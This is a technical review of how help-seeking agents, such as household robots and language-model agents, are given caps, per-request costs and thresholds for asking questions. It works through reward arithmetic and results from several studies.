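Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a household robot that needs a different kind of help, because it has to find out which cup its user means. In this task, called ASK-TO-ACT, the robot looks around for the candidates and asks yes-or-no questions about their colour or type, location and size. A language model plays the user. At each step, the robot's policy, a small model that handles images and text, either picks one of 116 ready-made skills, such as "pick up the apple", or asks a question.

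The robot can't tell by looking which cup the user wants. In new homes, a version that couldn't ask questions succeeded 33.7% of the time, slightly worse than the 37.3% from picking a candidate at random and carrying it perfectly. The robot succeeded 89.8% of the time when it could ask. On new tasks with more candidates to tell apart, the rates were 22.4% without questions and 65.2% with them.

The robot learned by reinforcement learning, so the limit on questions is part of the reward. At each step it receives:

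- 10 for completing the task
- 2.5 for completing a useful part of it, such as picking up the right cup
- a bonus for a question that narrows down the candidates, with all such bonuses in an episode adding up to 1
- −0.05 for a question beyond the limit B
- −0.01 for every step

By default, the limit B equals K, the smallest number of questions that can settle the task. In a separate experiment, Ramrakhya and colleagues trained policies with B set to K, K + 1, K + 2 and K + 4.

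The paper calls B a budget and an upper bound, but the agent can keep asking questions after it reaches B. The reward equation subtracts 0.05 × max(0, N − B) from an episode with N questions, so the first B questions carry no penalty and each later one has a per-request cost of 0.05.

The penalty is also so small that it would take 200 questions over the limit to cancel out one success. The training algorithm discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay, which matters more than the penalty. If success is ten steps away, one more step lowers its value by about 0.09. Adding the penalty for the question and the per-step penalty brings the total to about 0.15, so a question over the limit is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by as little as two percentage points.

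The robot also has little reason to ration its free questions, because saving one for later can avoid at most one penalty of 0.05.

With the default limit, the trained robot asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions in new homes and 2.5 times the minimum on new tasks. A ratio of 2.6 means asking about five questions when two would have been enough. In some episodes on the new tasks, the robot asked 10 to 15 questions. A cap at K would have prevented most of the extra questions, but it is unknown how much it would have reduced the success rate.

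The limit still had some effect. Ramrakhya and colleagues report that success rates and question ratios both rose as B increased. They plot the results for the four values of B but give exact numbers only for the default policy, so the gain in success from each extra free question can't be calculated. Success and questions also rise together when an ordinary per-request cost is lowered, so the pattern doesn't show that the policies had learned to work within a fixed number of questions.

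The bonus for useful questions probably did more than the limit to shape what the robot asked, since a limit on the number of questions can't teach an agent which ones are worth asking. Without the bonus, and with a reward only for completing parts of the task, the robot asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded 34.9% of the time in new homes, no better than guessing. With a reward for success alone, it never asked and never succeeded.

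Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained the same base model to imitate about 40,000 successful demonstrations, and the resulting robot asked fewer questions. In new homes it asked 1.5 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded 48.2% of the time. On new tasks it asked 0.8 times the minimum, too few to settle every task even if each question had been a good one, and succeeded 34.1% of the time. Both success rates were far below those from reinforcement learning.

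### What to count and how to scale it

Nguyen and colleagues cap the number of requests, but they calculate the cap from the share of steps that help covers. Ten assisted steps in a 25-step episode could come from ten one-move replies or from two or three four-move replies. For a human helper, the interruption is often most of the burden, so fewer, longer replies are easier. One-move replies, however, let the robot check after each move whether it still needs help. When the helper is a paid model, the bill also depends on the length of its replies, so a cap on requests alone wouldn't limit it.

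The number of questions an agent needs depends on how much information each answer can give. Suppose a home has four cups, with one red and one white in each of two rooms, the kitchen and the living room. An agent limited to yes-or-no questions needs two to be sure which cup the user means. An agent that may ask "which cup do you mean?" needs only one, so a cap of two leaves it a spare question. Before copying a cap from another study, a designer should check what a single request could obtain in that study.

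The cap should also grow with the need for help, which is hard to measure in advance. Task length is a convenient substitute, but for tasks of the same length the formula allows as many requests in a familiar building as in an unfamiliar one, where Nguyen and colleagues' robot gained more from them. K is closer to the real need, but it comes from a language model that is given a full description of the home and the object the user wants. A robot in a real home doesn't have this information, and its owner can't limit it to one question more than necessary because neither of them knows how many are necessary.

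Language-model agents often have no reliable step count either. tianpan.co's *Clarification Budgets* (2026), a practitioner's guide, sets the allowance by type of task, with no questions for a quick lookup, two for a support conversation and four for a complicated account set-up. These numbers are illustrative and not backed by test results, but a company could set its own starting values from existing records of how many questions each type of task took, then adjust them.

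### Blocking the request or penalising it

How a designer should block requests over the cap depends on whether asking takes up a step. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the robot decides whether to ask for help and then moves within the same step, so a refused request wastes no time. In ASK-TO-ACT, a question takes the place of a move, so if the software refused questions but left the option open, the robot could waste many steps asking. In that case, the designer should remove the option once the allowance is used up, as Asmar and Kochenderfer do in their pursuit game.

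A penalty for exceeding the allowance lets the agent keep asking when it badly needs help, and the designer has to decide how great that need must be. For the allowance to act like a cap, the penalty would have to exceed all the reward the agent could still receive, which in ASK-TO-ACT means a penalty above 10. Even then, a trained policy can make mistakes, so a designer who has promised a user a maximum should also block further requests in software.

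An agent that is told how many requests remain may ignore the number. Ramp Labs, the finance company Ramp's research group, put a live counter into the prompt of coding agents with a budget of 50,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. The counter came with a warning that the task would fail if the budget ran out. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the counter. They may still have taken it into account, and the budget covered tokens rather than requests for help. These agents also had the number only in their prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues trained their search agents with the budget in view. A designer who adds a counter to an off-the-shelf model should at least check that the model behaves differently when the number changes.

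### When no requests are left

A capped agent will eventually get lost with no help requests left. Nguyen and colleagues' robot then continues without help. The last set of directions stays attached to the front of its instruction, even after the robot has followed them, because only a new request would replace them. The robot can't report that it is lost. It can only keep moving until its steps run out or stop, and stopping counts as an answer whether or not the towel is there.

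The robot has at least practised navigating with no requests left, because training continues after it uses the last one. It chooses its own moves, and the navigation teacher marks the right one at each step. If training episodes ended when the requests ran out, the robot would never learn what to do next.

Carrying on makes sense in navigation because the robot may still find what it needs by itself, for example by turning a corner and seeing the kitchen. With the four cups, a robot that has used its only question still has two candidates, and further searching won't tell it which one the user wants. It has a 50% chance of bringing the right cup, or 25% if it wasn't allowed any questions. A cap that is one request too low therefore does more damage when only the user knows the missing information.

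tianpan.co recommends that an agent with no questions left should commit to an answer, even if it is uncertain. The argument is that a firm limit pushes the agent to spend its questions on what matters most. This is reasonable when a wrong guess is cheap, as it is with a cup. It is much less so when the agent is about to delete files or send a payment, and there the agent needs the option to stop and say what it couldn't establish. Such a message takes some of the user's time, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer, so it needn't count as a request.

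In a third arrangement, used for the coding agents at Ramp Labs, a run that uses up its token budget needs approval to continue and otherwise ends with the task incomplete. Help requests could work the same way, with the agent asking after three questions whether it may ask more. This protects the user from a long series of questions, but the request for approval is itself an interruption. If most tasks reach the cap, it is too low, and the user has to answer an extra question each time.

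## Training an agent with a per-request cost

An agent trained with a per-request cost can ask for help any number of times, but each request reduces its reward. Training has to teach it which requests are worth that reduction, so the designer's main decision is how large the cost should be relative to the rest of the reward.

### Reading the cost as an exchange rate

Suppose the agent's reward is R higher for success than for failure, and each request subtracts c from it. A request then increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than c/R. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a request with a cost of 0.05 must raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points. If the reward is 2 for success and −2 for failure, R is 4, and the same request must raise it by more than only 1.25 points.

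A published per-request cost is hard to interpret without knowing the rewards used with it. Multiplying every reward and cost by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but if only the cost is multiplied by ten, help must raise the agent's expected reward by ten times as much to justify a request.

### Adding an asking policy to a finished robot

When Singh and colleagues built Ask4Help in 2022, the best robots for finding objects in simulated homes failed about half the time. The researchers froze one of these robots, a model called EmbCLIP, so that further training couldn't change it. They then trained a small separate network to decide at every step whether the robot or a helper should make the next move. The network bases each decision on the robot's internal memory of what it has observed.

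The robot has to find an object of a named type, such as an apple, and stop within a metre of it with the object in view. The helper is a planning program with access to the shortest route. Each time the robot asks for help, the helper makes one move for it.

Only the small network learns from the reward, so a badly chosen cost can't damage the robot's ability to navigate. But the robot can't learn from the help, and Singh and colleagues warn that it may ask repeatedly from the same spot.

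The robot learned to navigate in 45 homes, and the asking network learned in 15 others. Using separate homes avoids the problem with the towel robot, which was rarely lost while it was learning when to ask. The asking network needed little data. When it trained in only six homes, success fell by about two percentage points for the same amount of help.

The reward consists entirely of penalties:

- −10 if the episode fails
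- −1 the first time the robot uses help in an episode
- −0.01 for every step the helper takes

The trained policy used an average of 17 helped steps per episode. That much help costs 1 + 17 × 0.01 = 1.17. Failure costs 10, so the help is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 1.17/10, or about 12 percentage points.

If the penalty for failure were only 1, the best policy would be never to ask, because even a single helped step costs 1.01, more than failing does. With a penalty of 30, help lasting 17 steps would need to raise the chance of success by only about four percentage points to be worthwhile. Singh and colleagues trained one policy on penalties from 1 to 30 so that users could adjust the penalty later.

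These sums ignore discounting, which can matter a lot in long episodes because a request for help lowers the reward immediately, while a failure lowers it at the end. If training discounts rewards by 1% per step, as Ramrakhya and colleagues did with their household robot, a failure 100 steps away counts for 3.7 instead of 10. The 17 helped steps would then have to add about 32 points. A designer should therefore include the discount when working out the break-even.

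### Why the first request costs more

Singh and colleagues give two reasons for the large first charge. It discourages the robot from asking at all in episodes it could finish alone. It also reflects that once somebody has stopped what they were doing to help, giving two moves is hardly more trouble than giving one.

The charge changes when the agent should ask for help. With a flat cost, the agent can ignore its earlier requests. Here it needs to know whether it has already incurred the charge, because the gain needed to justify asking drops from about 10 percentage points for the first helped step to 0.1 for each later one. The first request also lowers the cost of help for the rest of the episode, so it can be worthwhile even when its own gain is too small. Suppose two helped steps would each add six points, worth 0.6 in reward. One alone would not justify its cost of 1.01, but the two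 together would add 1.2 and cost 1.02.

Under this scheme, a robot that asks at step 10, continues alone for 90 steps and then asks again has interrupted the person twice but incurred the large charge only once. A designer who cares mainly about interruptions could instead apply a charge of 1 every time control passes from the robot to the helper.

### What the help achieved

In homes that neither network had seen, success rose from 52% to 86%, with the expert taking about 13% of the steps. The 34-point gain was worth 3.4 in reward, roughly three times the penalty for 17 helped steps. When the expert took 17% of the steps, success exceeded 92%. A helper that stepped in at random had to take 41% of the steps for success to exceed 90%.

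A planner that knows the shortest route would make the robot unnecessary in a real home, so Singh and colleagues also tested other helpers. In 131 episodes, they had 11 people answer the requests through a screen showing the robot's view and a map. In the same episodes they also tried planners that replaced some of their moves with random ones. The asking policy was the same throughout:

| Helper | Expert proportion | Success rate |
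|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.7% |
| Planner | 11.1% | 87.7% |
| People | 12.3% | 81.6% |
| Planner, 40% random moves | 12.0% | 80.2% |
| Planner, 80% random moves | 19.9% | 61.8% |

People did almost as well as the planner, falling short by about eight episodes. In many of the failures, people ended the episode with the object in sight but more than a metre away. These failures are a problem with the instructions more than with the asking policy.

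In the last row, where four moves in five were random, the robot used more help and got much less from it. On the full test set, this helper added 14.7 points, worth about 1.5 in reward, but the charges for its help came to as much as about the same amount. The policy had trained only with a perfect planner, so it had no chance to learn that answers could be wrong. A per-request cost protects a helper from pointless requests only if the agent can tell that the help is poor.

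Singh and colleagues also applied the method to rearranging rooms, where the robot has to put objects back as they were in an earlier picture. The robot succeeded 6.9% of the time alone and 90.4% of the time with the asking policy. This was close to the 92.8% achieved when the helper did everything, but the expert proportion was 39%. A weak robot can become reliable this way, but it takes up much more of somebody's time.

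### The same idea at other prices

*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) trains a robot to ask questions in words during short household tasks, such as "grab the fork". It can ask where an object is, what it looks like, or which way to turn. The robot earns 1 for success and loses 0.01 for each step, 0.05 for each question, and 0.1 for an invalid question, such as one about an object unrelated to the task. In unfamiliar rooms, it succeeded 18.3% of the time without questions and 33.6% with an average of 0.71 questions per task. Its success rate was slightly lower, at 32.0%, when it was given every relevant answer at the start, an average of 3.24 per task.

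Set side by side, the costs look quite different once each is divided by what success is worth:

| Robot | Success minus failure | Cost | Rise in success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, first helped step | 10 | 1.01 | 10.1 points |
| Singh and colleagues, each later step | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues, valid question | 1 | 0.05 | 5 points |
| Chi and colleagues, lowest cost | 4 | 0.1 | 2.5 points |
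| Chi and colleagues, highest cost | 4 | 0.5 | 12.5 points |

The table counts only the rewards for finishing, and leaves out discounting and the smaller rewards along the way.

The baseline to beat is again a simple check on the agent's uncertainty, such as asking whenever its two most likely moves have similar probabilities. In Chi and colleagues' tests, this rule had a success rate of 81%, compared with 73% for the learned policy, at about two questions per task. But when 40% of the answers were wrong, the rule's success rate fell to 56%, compared with 72% for the learned policy.

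The other comparisons favour learning. In room rearrangement, the rule needed an expert proportion of 63% to match Ask4Help's performance at 39%. Gao and colleagues' learned policy, when it could ask only at the start of a task, succeeded 32.7% of the time with an average of 0.37 questions, compared with 29.5% and 0.52 for a version of the rule that asked random questions. A learned policy can therefore outperform a rule in some settings, although the towel robot's asking network did not.

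### Agents that always ask or never ask

The simplest reason an agent asks constantly is that the per-request cost is too low. Gao and colleagues cut this cost to 0.002 and let the robot ask at every step instead of every fifth step. It then asked 21.39 questions per task, but its success rate in unfamiliar rooms rose by only 1.1 percentage points, or about one extra success for every 1,900 extra questions. Because both settings changed at once, the lower cost may not fully explain the increase in questions. Limiting how often the agent may ask also reduces asking. At the normal cost, letting the robot ask only every tenth step halved the number of questions and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point.

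A weak agent can also ask constantly at a per-request cost that suits a stronger one. In Ask4Help, a randomly moving robot used 27 helped steps per episode, for a total penalty of 1.27, far less than the penalty of 10 for failing. Raising the cost would have reduced asking but increased failures, so the robot itself needed to improve.

Extra rewards can cause the same problem less visibly. Chi and colleagues first rewarded their robot each time it got closer to the target. Such *reward shaping*, which gives an agent frequent rewards on the way to a distant goal, usually speeds up learning. But their helper always gave the next move on the shortest path, so every question led to more reward for progress, whether or not the robot needed the answer. An extra reward for staying close to the described route stopped the constant asking. They suggest this is because a robot on that route runs into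 fewer ambiguous situations.

A designer can avoid some of these side effects by making the hints cancel out. In their framework for requesting information, Nguyen and colleagues lower the robot's cost at each step by the distance it has moved toward its goal, or raise it by the distance it has moved away. Over a whole episode, these adjustments add up to an amount that depends only on the starting point, so they give the robot feedback at every step without changing the best policy for asking.

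Even so, training can produce unnecessary requests. Nguyen and colleagues' robot could ask for an intermediate destination, and in one experiment it could also ask for a further destination on the way to that one. With this added option, it asked for 4.5 intermediate destinations per task instead of 1.0 when searching for new types of object in familiar buildings, but its success rate barely changed. The researchers found that the network that predicts future costs underestimated them for these requests. A higher per-request cost might have reduced the requests, but it would also have suppressed them in unfamiliar buildings, where the extra destinations raised success from 21.6% to 33.5%.

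An agent stops asking when the cost of a question exceeds what help can add, and this can happen abruptly. In Chi and colleagues' tests in new buildings, each question raised the success rate by about 14 or 15 points on average at almost every cost. Raising the cost from 0.4 to 0.5 moved the break-even gain from 10 to 12.5 points, and questions fell from 0.85 to 0.15 per task. When most questions add about the same benefit, a small increase in cost can make nearly all of them not worth asking.

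An agent may also stop asking before it has learned to use the answers. Early in training, a question always lowers the agent's reward, and the agent can't yet act on the answer. Ramrakhya and colleagues' household robot never asked when it was rewarded only for success, even though questions within its limit carried no penalty. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by training both parts of their system before introducing the per-request cost. The part that acts learned to use answers, and the part that asks learned to copy questions from human annotators. After training with the cost, their robot asked about as often as the annotators, who averaged 0.66 questions per task.

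### Prices that get in the way of the task

A cost can also stop an agent from learning the task itself, particularly when it applies to more than requests. Nguyen and colleagues normally penalize their robot 0.01 for every request and every move, and 1 for each location still between it and the goal when it stops. With these penalties, it made 4.8 requests and 11.1 moves per task, and its success rate in unfamiliar buildings rose from 3.0% to 19.8%.

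At a higher charge of 0.5 per action, the robot stopped immediately in every episode and failed every task. A move in the right direction saves 1 and incurs the 0.5 charge, so a perfect navigator would still have moved. But if a wrong move takes the robot one location further away, moving is worthwhile only when the robot is more than 75% sure of the direction. A robot that needs help to find its way is rarely that sure, and asking first would add another 0.5 charge. A designer can avoid this by charging for requests separately from moves and checking that an agent without help still attempts the task.

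Too small a penalty for asking can do similar damage. In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a robot that could ask where the target was in its camera view. The only penalty for a question was 0.01 for the time it took, while success earned a reward of 10. With the helper available, the robot found familiar objects in familiar rooms 70.9% of the time. Without the helper, it found them only 4.8% of the time, compared with 35.2% for a robot that had trained alone. It had probably relied on the helper to recognise objects and never learned to do so itself. Freezing a competent robot, as Singh and colleagues did, prevents both kinds of damage.

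Freezing doesn't solve every learning problem. In room rearrangement, a penalty for failure alone gave Singh and colleagues' asking network too little to learn from, because the robot failed about 93% of the time whatever it tried. They replaced the penalty with a reward for partial progress in tidying the room. This made training possible but made the exchange rate between requests and success harder to interpret, because the benefit of a request now included partial progress as well as finished rooms.

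### Different prices for different questions

A flat cost is the same for "Is this the right laptop?" and "Which way should I go?", even though the answer to the second gives the agent much more information. *Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate cost for each of four kinds of question: 0.103 for confirming that an object is the target, 0.162 for asking which room or area it is in, 0.182 for asking what it looks like, and 0.240 for asking for a direction or route.

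Zhao and colleagues derived these costs from 18,385 texts in five collections of human-written navigation instructions, dialogues and object descriptions. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, marked the clues in each text, such as a colour, a room name or a turn. It scored each clue's importance, rated how much the clue would narrow the search, and ranked the clues within each text. The researchers combined three measures for each type of clue: its average importance, how often the model rated it highly informative, and how often it ranked first. They then averaged the results within each kind of question and rescaled the averages into costs.

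The costs therefore come from human writing, but nobody said how much of a burden it was to answer a question. They measure how much the answer helps the robot. That suits Zhao and colleagues, who want to judge how well a robot manages by itself. It is a poor guide to burden, since telling a robot that a laptop is silver may take as much effort as telling it to turn left. An agent trained with these costs would also be penalized most for the questions that help it most. If costs rose in exact proportion to usefulness, every kind of question would give the same benefit per unit of cost.

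A successful episode scores e to the power of minus the total cost, and a failed one scores 0. One route question reduces the value of a success from 1 to 0.79, and three reduce it to 0.49. A route question is therefore worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by at least 1.27. A robot with a 50% chance would need to reach 64%, while one with a 10% chance would need to reach only 13%. Under an ordinary per-request cost, both would need the same rise in percentage points. This score penalizes questions less for robots that are likely to fail, because questions in failed episodes don't lower the score.

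Zhao and colleagues put these costs in the instructions for a ready-made model instead of training with them. They also tell the model how many questions it has left. When another navigation system received the same information, it asked 3.44 questions per task instead of 8.25, and its success rate fell only from 26.7% to 26.0%, so most of its earlier questions were evidently unnecessary. But the system had both the costs and the remaining budget, so the result doesn't show that the costs alone made it ask fewer questions.

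### When the agent can look for the answer itself

Many agents can look for an answer themselves instead of asking. For example, an agent arranging a purchase that doesn't know the latest acceptable delivery date could ask the manager or look through earlier orders. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) derives the best policy for such an agent mathematically. It includes a fee for sending a question, which represents the interruption, and a separate cost for the time taken to answer it.

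In their example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer. If they do, each search finds it half the time. A search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1, and so does an answer. The manager is available in half of all periods. A higher fee makes the agent tolerate more failed searches before it asks:

| Fee for sending a question | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
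| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

Raising the fee has less and less effect because every failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after six failures the chance is about 1%. Raising the fee twentyfold, from 3 to 60, therefore adds only five searches.

When the fee is low, the agent asks immediately, keeps searching until the manager is free, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. This option can make asking more attractive. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, it raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, but the total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55 because the task finishes sooner. An agent with other work may also be right to ask earlier, since it can do that work while it waits. Counting only requests would underrate both agents.

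### Several agents sharing one person

So far, each agent's per-request cost has depended only on its own task. When several agents share one helper, answering one agent also delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately can always identify the right question to answer first.

Their proof is a counterexample with a manager who answers one question per period. The agents can search the records, and one search settles whether the answer is there:

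- Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and its answer is in the records with 75% probability.
- Task B costs 1 per period, with a 10% probability.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the manager knows the answer.

With A and B alone, the manager should answer A first. The first period costs the same either way, so the choice depends on the expected further cost. If the manager answers A while B's agent searches, there is a 90% chance that B still needs an answer in the next period, at a cost of 1.1 including fees, so the expected further cost is 0.99. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 25% chance that A still needs an answer, at a cost of 4.1, so the expected further cost is 1.025.

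Once C is added, the manager should answer B first. Answering A first will probably leave both B and C waiting, with an expected further cost of 2.04. If the manager answers B first, A's search usually succeeds and leaves only C waiting, so the expected further cost is 1.75.

Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score based on each task alone would be the same in both cases. But it would have to put A above B in the first case and B above A in the second, which is impossible.

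The proof rules out a perfect score of this kind, but an imperfect one may be good enough. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that ignored the delays to other tasks had a cost 1.24% above the best possible on average and 21% above it in the worst case. The policy asked too often and searched too little. The problem grows with more agents. Wang and colleagues' method adds a penalty for the delay that each pair of tasks causes by sharing the person. With 48 tasks, its cost was 12.1% lower than that of the policy without this penalty.

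In the simplest case, two tasks both need the person to proceed, and the charge is the smaller of their per-period delay costs multiplied by the average wait for an answer. If delays cost 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the charge is 2. This is an opportunity cost like the one under a cap, except that it falls on another task. An agent trained alone with a fixed cost cannot account for it, so a per-request cost that works well for one agent will usually be too low when many agents share the same person.

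## Finding the cost that gives a wanted number of requests

A user who wants to limit an agent's requests will usually name a number, such as "about two per task". A training method based on a per-request cost can't use that number directly. The designer has to find a cost at which the trained agent asks about twice per task, and can't tell from the number alone whether that cost is 0.02 or 0.2.

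### Searching over the cost

Raising the cost never makes the best policy ask more. Suppose one policy is best at cost c₁ and another at a higher cost c₂, with success rates S₁ and S₂ and average requests N₁ and N₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own cost:

S₁ − c₁N₁ ≥ S₂ − c₁N₂

S₂ − c₂N₂ ≥ S₁ − c₂N₁

Adding the two lines gives (c₂ − c₁)(N₁ − N₂) ≥ 0, so N₂ can't exceed N₁. The designer can therefore try a cost, raise it if the agent asks too often, lower it if the agent asks too rarely, and halve the remaining range each time.

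If the search ends at a cost where the best policy averages exactly two requests, no other policy that averages two or fewer succeeds more often, because one that did would also have a higher score after subtracting the cost. A per-request cost can therefore replace an average budget A. The Lagrangian of the budget problem is E[S] − c(E[N] − A), and since cA is a constant, the policy that maximises it also maximises E[S] − cE[N], the score with an ordinary cost of c per request.

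Trying a new cost normally means training a new agent, so narrowing the range of possible costs from between 0 and 1 to a width of 0.01 takes seven training runs. Singi and colleagues trained agents with a per-request cost on small grid maps, and each agent used about 70,000 expert calls during training. Seven agents would need about 490,000 calls, which is far too many for a human expert, though a program could handle them.

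Late in the search, a small increase in the cost can also make an agent almost stop asking for help, as it did with Chi and colleagues' robot. A cost that gives an intermediate number of requests may be hard to find, or may not exist.

### One set of data for every cost

Min and colleagues avoid the repeated training. They write r for the per-request cost and split the value of a state s into two parts:

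V(s) = S(s) − r × M(s)

S(s) is the expected success from that state onwards and M(s) is the expected number of requests, both under the best policy for that r. Asking is worthwhile if the success it adds exceeds r times the requests it adds. Dividing gives the rule:

ask when r < Δp / ΔM

Δp is the gain from help, and ΔM is the number of extra requests caused by asking, including this one and any change in the number of later requests.

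Suppose asking raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. The agent would make an average of 0.6 later requests if it carried on alone and 0.2 if it asked. Including the current request, asking leads to 1.2 requests instead of 0.6, so ΔM is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The agent should ask at any cost below 0.5.

Anyone implementing the method should check the formula for ΔM. Min and colleagues multiply each request count by the matching chance of success before subtracting, which gives 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66 in this example and lowers the ratio to 0.45. Substituting the split into the equation for V instead gives the difference between the request counts without this weighting. Dividing by ΔM also fails when one request now prevents two later. ΔM is then −1, the ratio is negative, and the rule rejects a request that raises success and reduces the total number of requests.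 Comparing Δp with r × ΔM avoids this.

The full method has three stages:

1. The researchers run the agent on its training tasks with help at random steps. They use seven rates of help, from never to always, and repeat each three times. From these runs they record how often each state leads to each other state, with and without help. They also train a language model to estimate the chance of success from a state.
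2. For a chosen r, a program starts with M at zero everywhere. It works out M for each state with and without a request, applies the rule, and repeats until the numbers settle. The value of M at the starting state is the predicted number of requests per task. If that misses the target, the program changes r and starts again.
3. A second language model learns to copy the final decisions, so that it can also decide in states missing from the table.

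The second stage is *dynamic programming*, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. It takes minutes, needs no graphics processors, and makes no new requests. The model that copies the decisions needs training only once, after the search.

The first stage takes many requests, though. Judging by the length of the test episodes, 21 runs per task would involve roughly 90 requests, or some 90,000 over the 1,000 training tasks. A single agent in Singi and colleagues' work used fewer, but the 90,000 requests cover every cost the designer might want to try. That is still far too many for a human helper. Min and colleagues used stronger models and a search program as helpers.

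Sowietzki and colleagues also reuse old data. They trained their controller at a cost setting of 0.10, then used the same episodes to recalculate its decisions for 0.35 and 0.50. They caution that this isn't equivalent to retraining, since all the data came from an agent acting under the low cost setting. Min and colleagues' random requests cover a wider range of behaviour.

### How close the search came

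Min and colleagues tested a small Llama model on two kinds of household chore. In the easier kind, the agent fetches an object and puts it somewhere. In the harder kind, it has only a vague hint about where things are, and a person may have moved them. The helper was a better-trained model of the same size. The "threshold" rows describe an agent that asks whenever its estimated chance of success is low:

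| When the agent asks | Requests, harder tasks | Success, harder tasks | Requests, easier tasks | Success, easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% of steps | 1.1 | 47.5% | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| Random, 30% of steps | 2.9 | 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Threshold, stricter | 1.0 | 42.5% | 0.6 | 32.5% |
| Threshold, looser | 1.8 | 42.5% | 3.2 | 57.5% |
| Learned, high cost | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.2 | 47.5% |
| Learned, middle cost | 1.0 | 62.5% | 1.6 | 60% |
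| Learned, low cost | 2.2 | 60% | 2.9 | 64.9% |

At about one request per harder task, the learned policy's success rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of random asking. This gap amounts to six tasks out of 40, so its size is uncertain, but the easier tasks show a similar pattern.

The predicted numbers of requests were less accurate. On the harder tasks, the program predicted 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 requests at the three costs, and the agent made 0.4, 1.0 and 2.2. When the helper was a search program that compared several possible moves, the prediction at the lowest cost was 1.3 requests, and the actual average was 3.2. A designer who chose a cost because the program predicted two requests would probably have ended up with about four.

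Part of the gap may come from discounting, because M gives less weight to later requests and so understates their number. The model trained to copy the decisions also makes mistakes, which may add to the gap. New tasks can't fully explain it, because the same gap appears on training tasks where the table covered the whole planned route. On those tasks, the agent made 1.86 requests at the lowest cost, about twice the prediction.

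The number of requests also depends on which examples the model learns to copy. When Min and colleagues trained the model only on states along the planned route, requests at the lowest cost rose to 5.86 per task on tasks where the table had gaps, compared with a predicted 0.76. Training on every recorded state reduced this to 1.81. The predictions are still useful for ranking costs, but the designer should measure actual requests on separate tasks and then shift the target.

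Lowering the cost didn't always improve success, either. On the harder tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 60%, a difference of one task. Min and colleagues report that frequent help led the small model into situations it had never learned to handle, where it chose impossible actions. They attribute about 75% of failures at what they call the high-cost setting to this, but their description of frequent help fits the low-cost setting.

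### Why a difficulty threshold is not enough

The threshold agent seems to be a simpler way to reach a target number of requests. The designer has an estimate of the chance of success in every state, so the agent could ask for help in the 10% of states where that estimate is lowest.

Min and colleagues found that this made the agent switch back and forth between asking for help and acting alone. It asked in a difficult state, and the helper's move raised its estimated chance of success above the threshold. The agent then took over, soon got into difficulty, and asked again. In their illustrated example, it kept doing this without escaping the difficult part of the task, while an agent that asked at random finished.

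A difficulty threshold doesn't account for how much help raises the chance of success or how many extra requests it leads to. Suppose that in one state help raises the chance of success from 20% to 30% and leads to two extra requests, a gain of 0.05 per extra request. In another state, help raises it from 60% to 80% and leads to one extra request, a gain of 0.2. At a cost of 0.1 per request, the agent should ask only in the second state, but a difficulty threshold picks the first because success without help is less likely there.

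Results with other models mostly agree. With the stronger GPT-4o as its helper, GPT-4o mini succeeded 30% of the time using the stricter threshold and 0.9 requests, against 48% using random asking and 1.2 requests. But with the search program as its helper, the looser threshold did better than random asking, succeeding 50% of the time with 2.5 requests, against 32.5% with 3.9.

The same estimates worked much better for choosing whole tasks to hand over, where there is one decision per task and control can't switch back and forth between the agent and the helper. When a helper with perfect routes took over the tasks flagged by the looser threshold, GPT-4o mini's success rate reached 75%, compared with 56% when the helper took over a random 70% of tasks.

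A different exit rule can also reduce toggling. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets a robot hand control to a person when its situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a high risk of failure. The robot takes control back only when the risk has fallen below the median for the states it has visited and its own choices are close to the person's. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger had 1.35 interruptions per successful episode, each lasting about 16 moves, while an older method, SafeDAgger, had 4.0 of about five moves each. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 trials and SafeDAgger in 17.

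That trade-off suits a person who minds being interrupted more than giving a long answer. Ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, they were interrupted 7.9 times on average instead of 22.1, the robots completed 9.2 tasks instead of 3.0, and the volunteers found 33 matching pairs instead of 17.7.

### Setting a threshold from a request rate

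Hoque and colleagues also avoid searching over costs. The user sets the share of steps at which the robot may interrupt, and the program calculates each threshold from the scores of states the robot has already visited. For a target of 1%, it picks the value that only 1% of those scores exceed. A target of two requests per task corresponds to 2% for a task of about 100 steps.

With a target of 1%, unfamiliar situations triggered interruptions at 1.15% of steps and high risk at 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as approximately within budget, which is fair for each trigger alone. But the person receives both kinds of interruption, and together they come to 1.94% of steps, almost twice the target. Someone who uses both triggers should set the thresholds based on the combined rate.

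The percentile only sets how often the robot asks for help, and whether those requests are useful depends on the score. Even a random score would hit the wanted rate.

### Asking when outcomes vary widely

Singi and colleagues' method, HULA, needs no expert during training. The agent learns to navigate alone and keeps two estimates for each situation, the expected total reward and the expected square of that reward. Together these give the variance, a measure of how widely outcomes differ:

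Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])²

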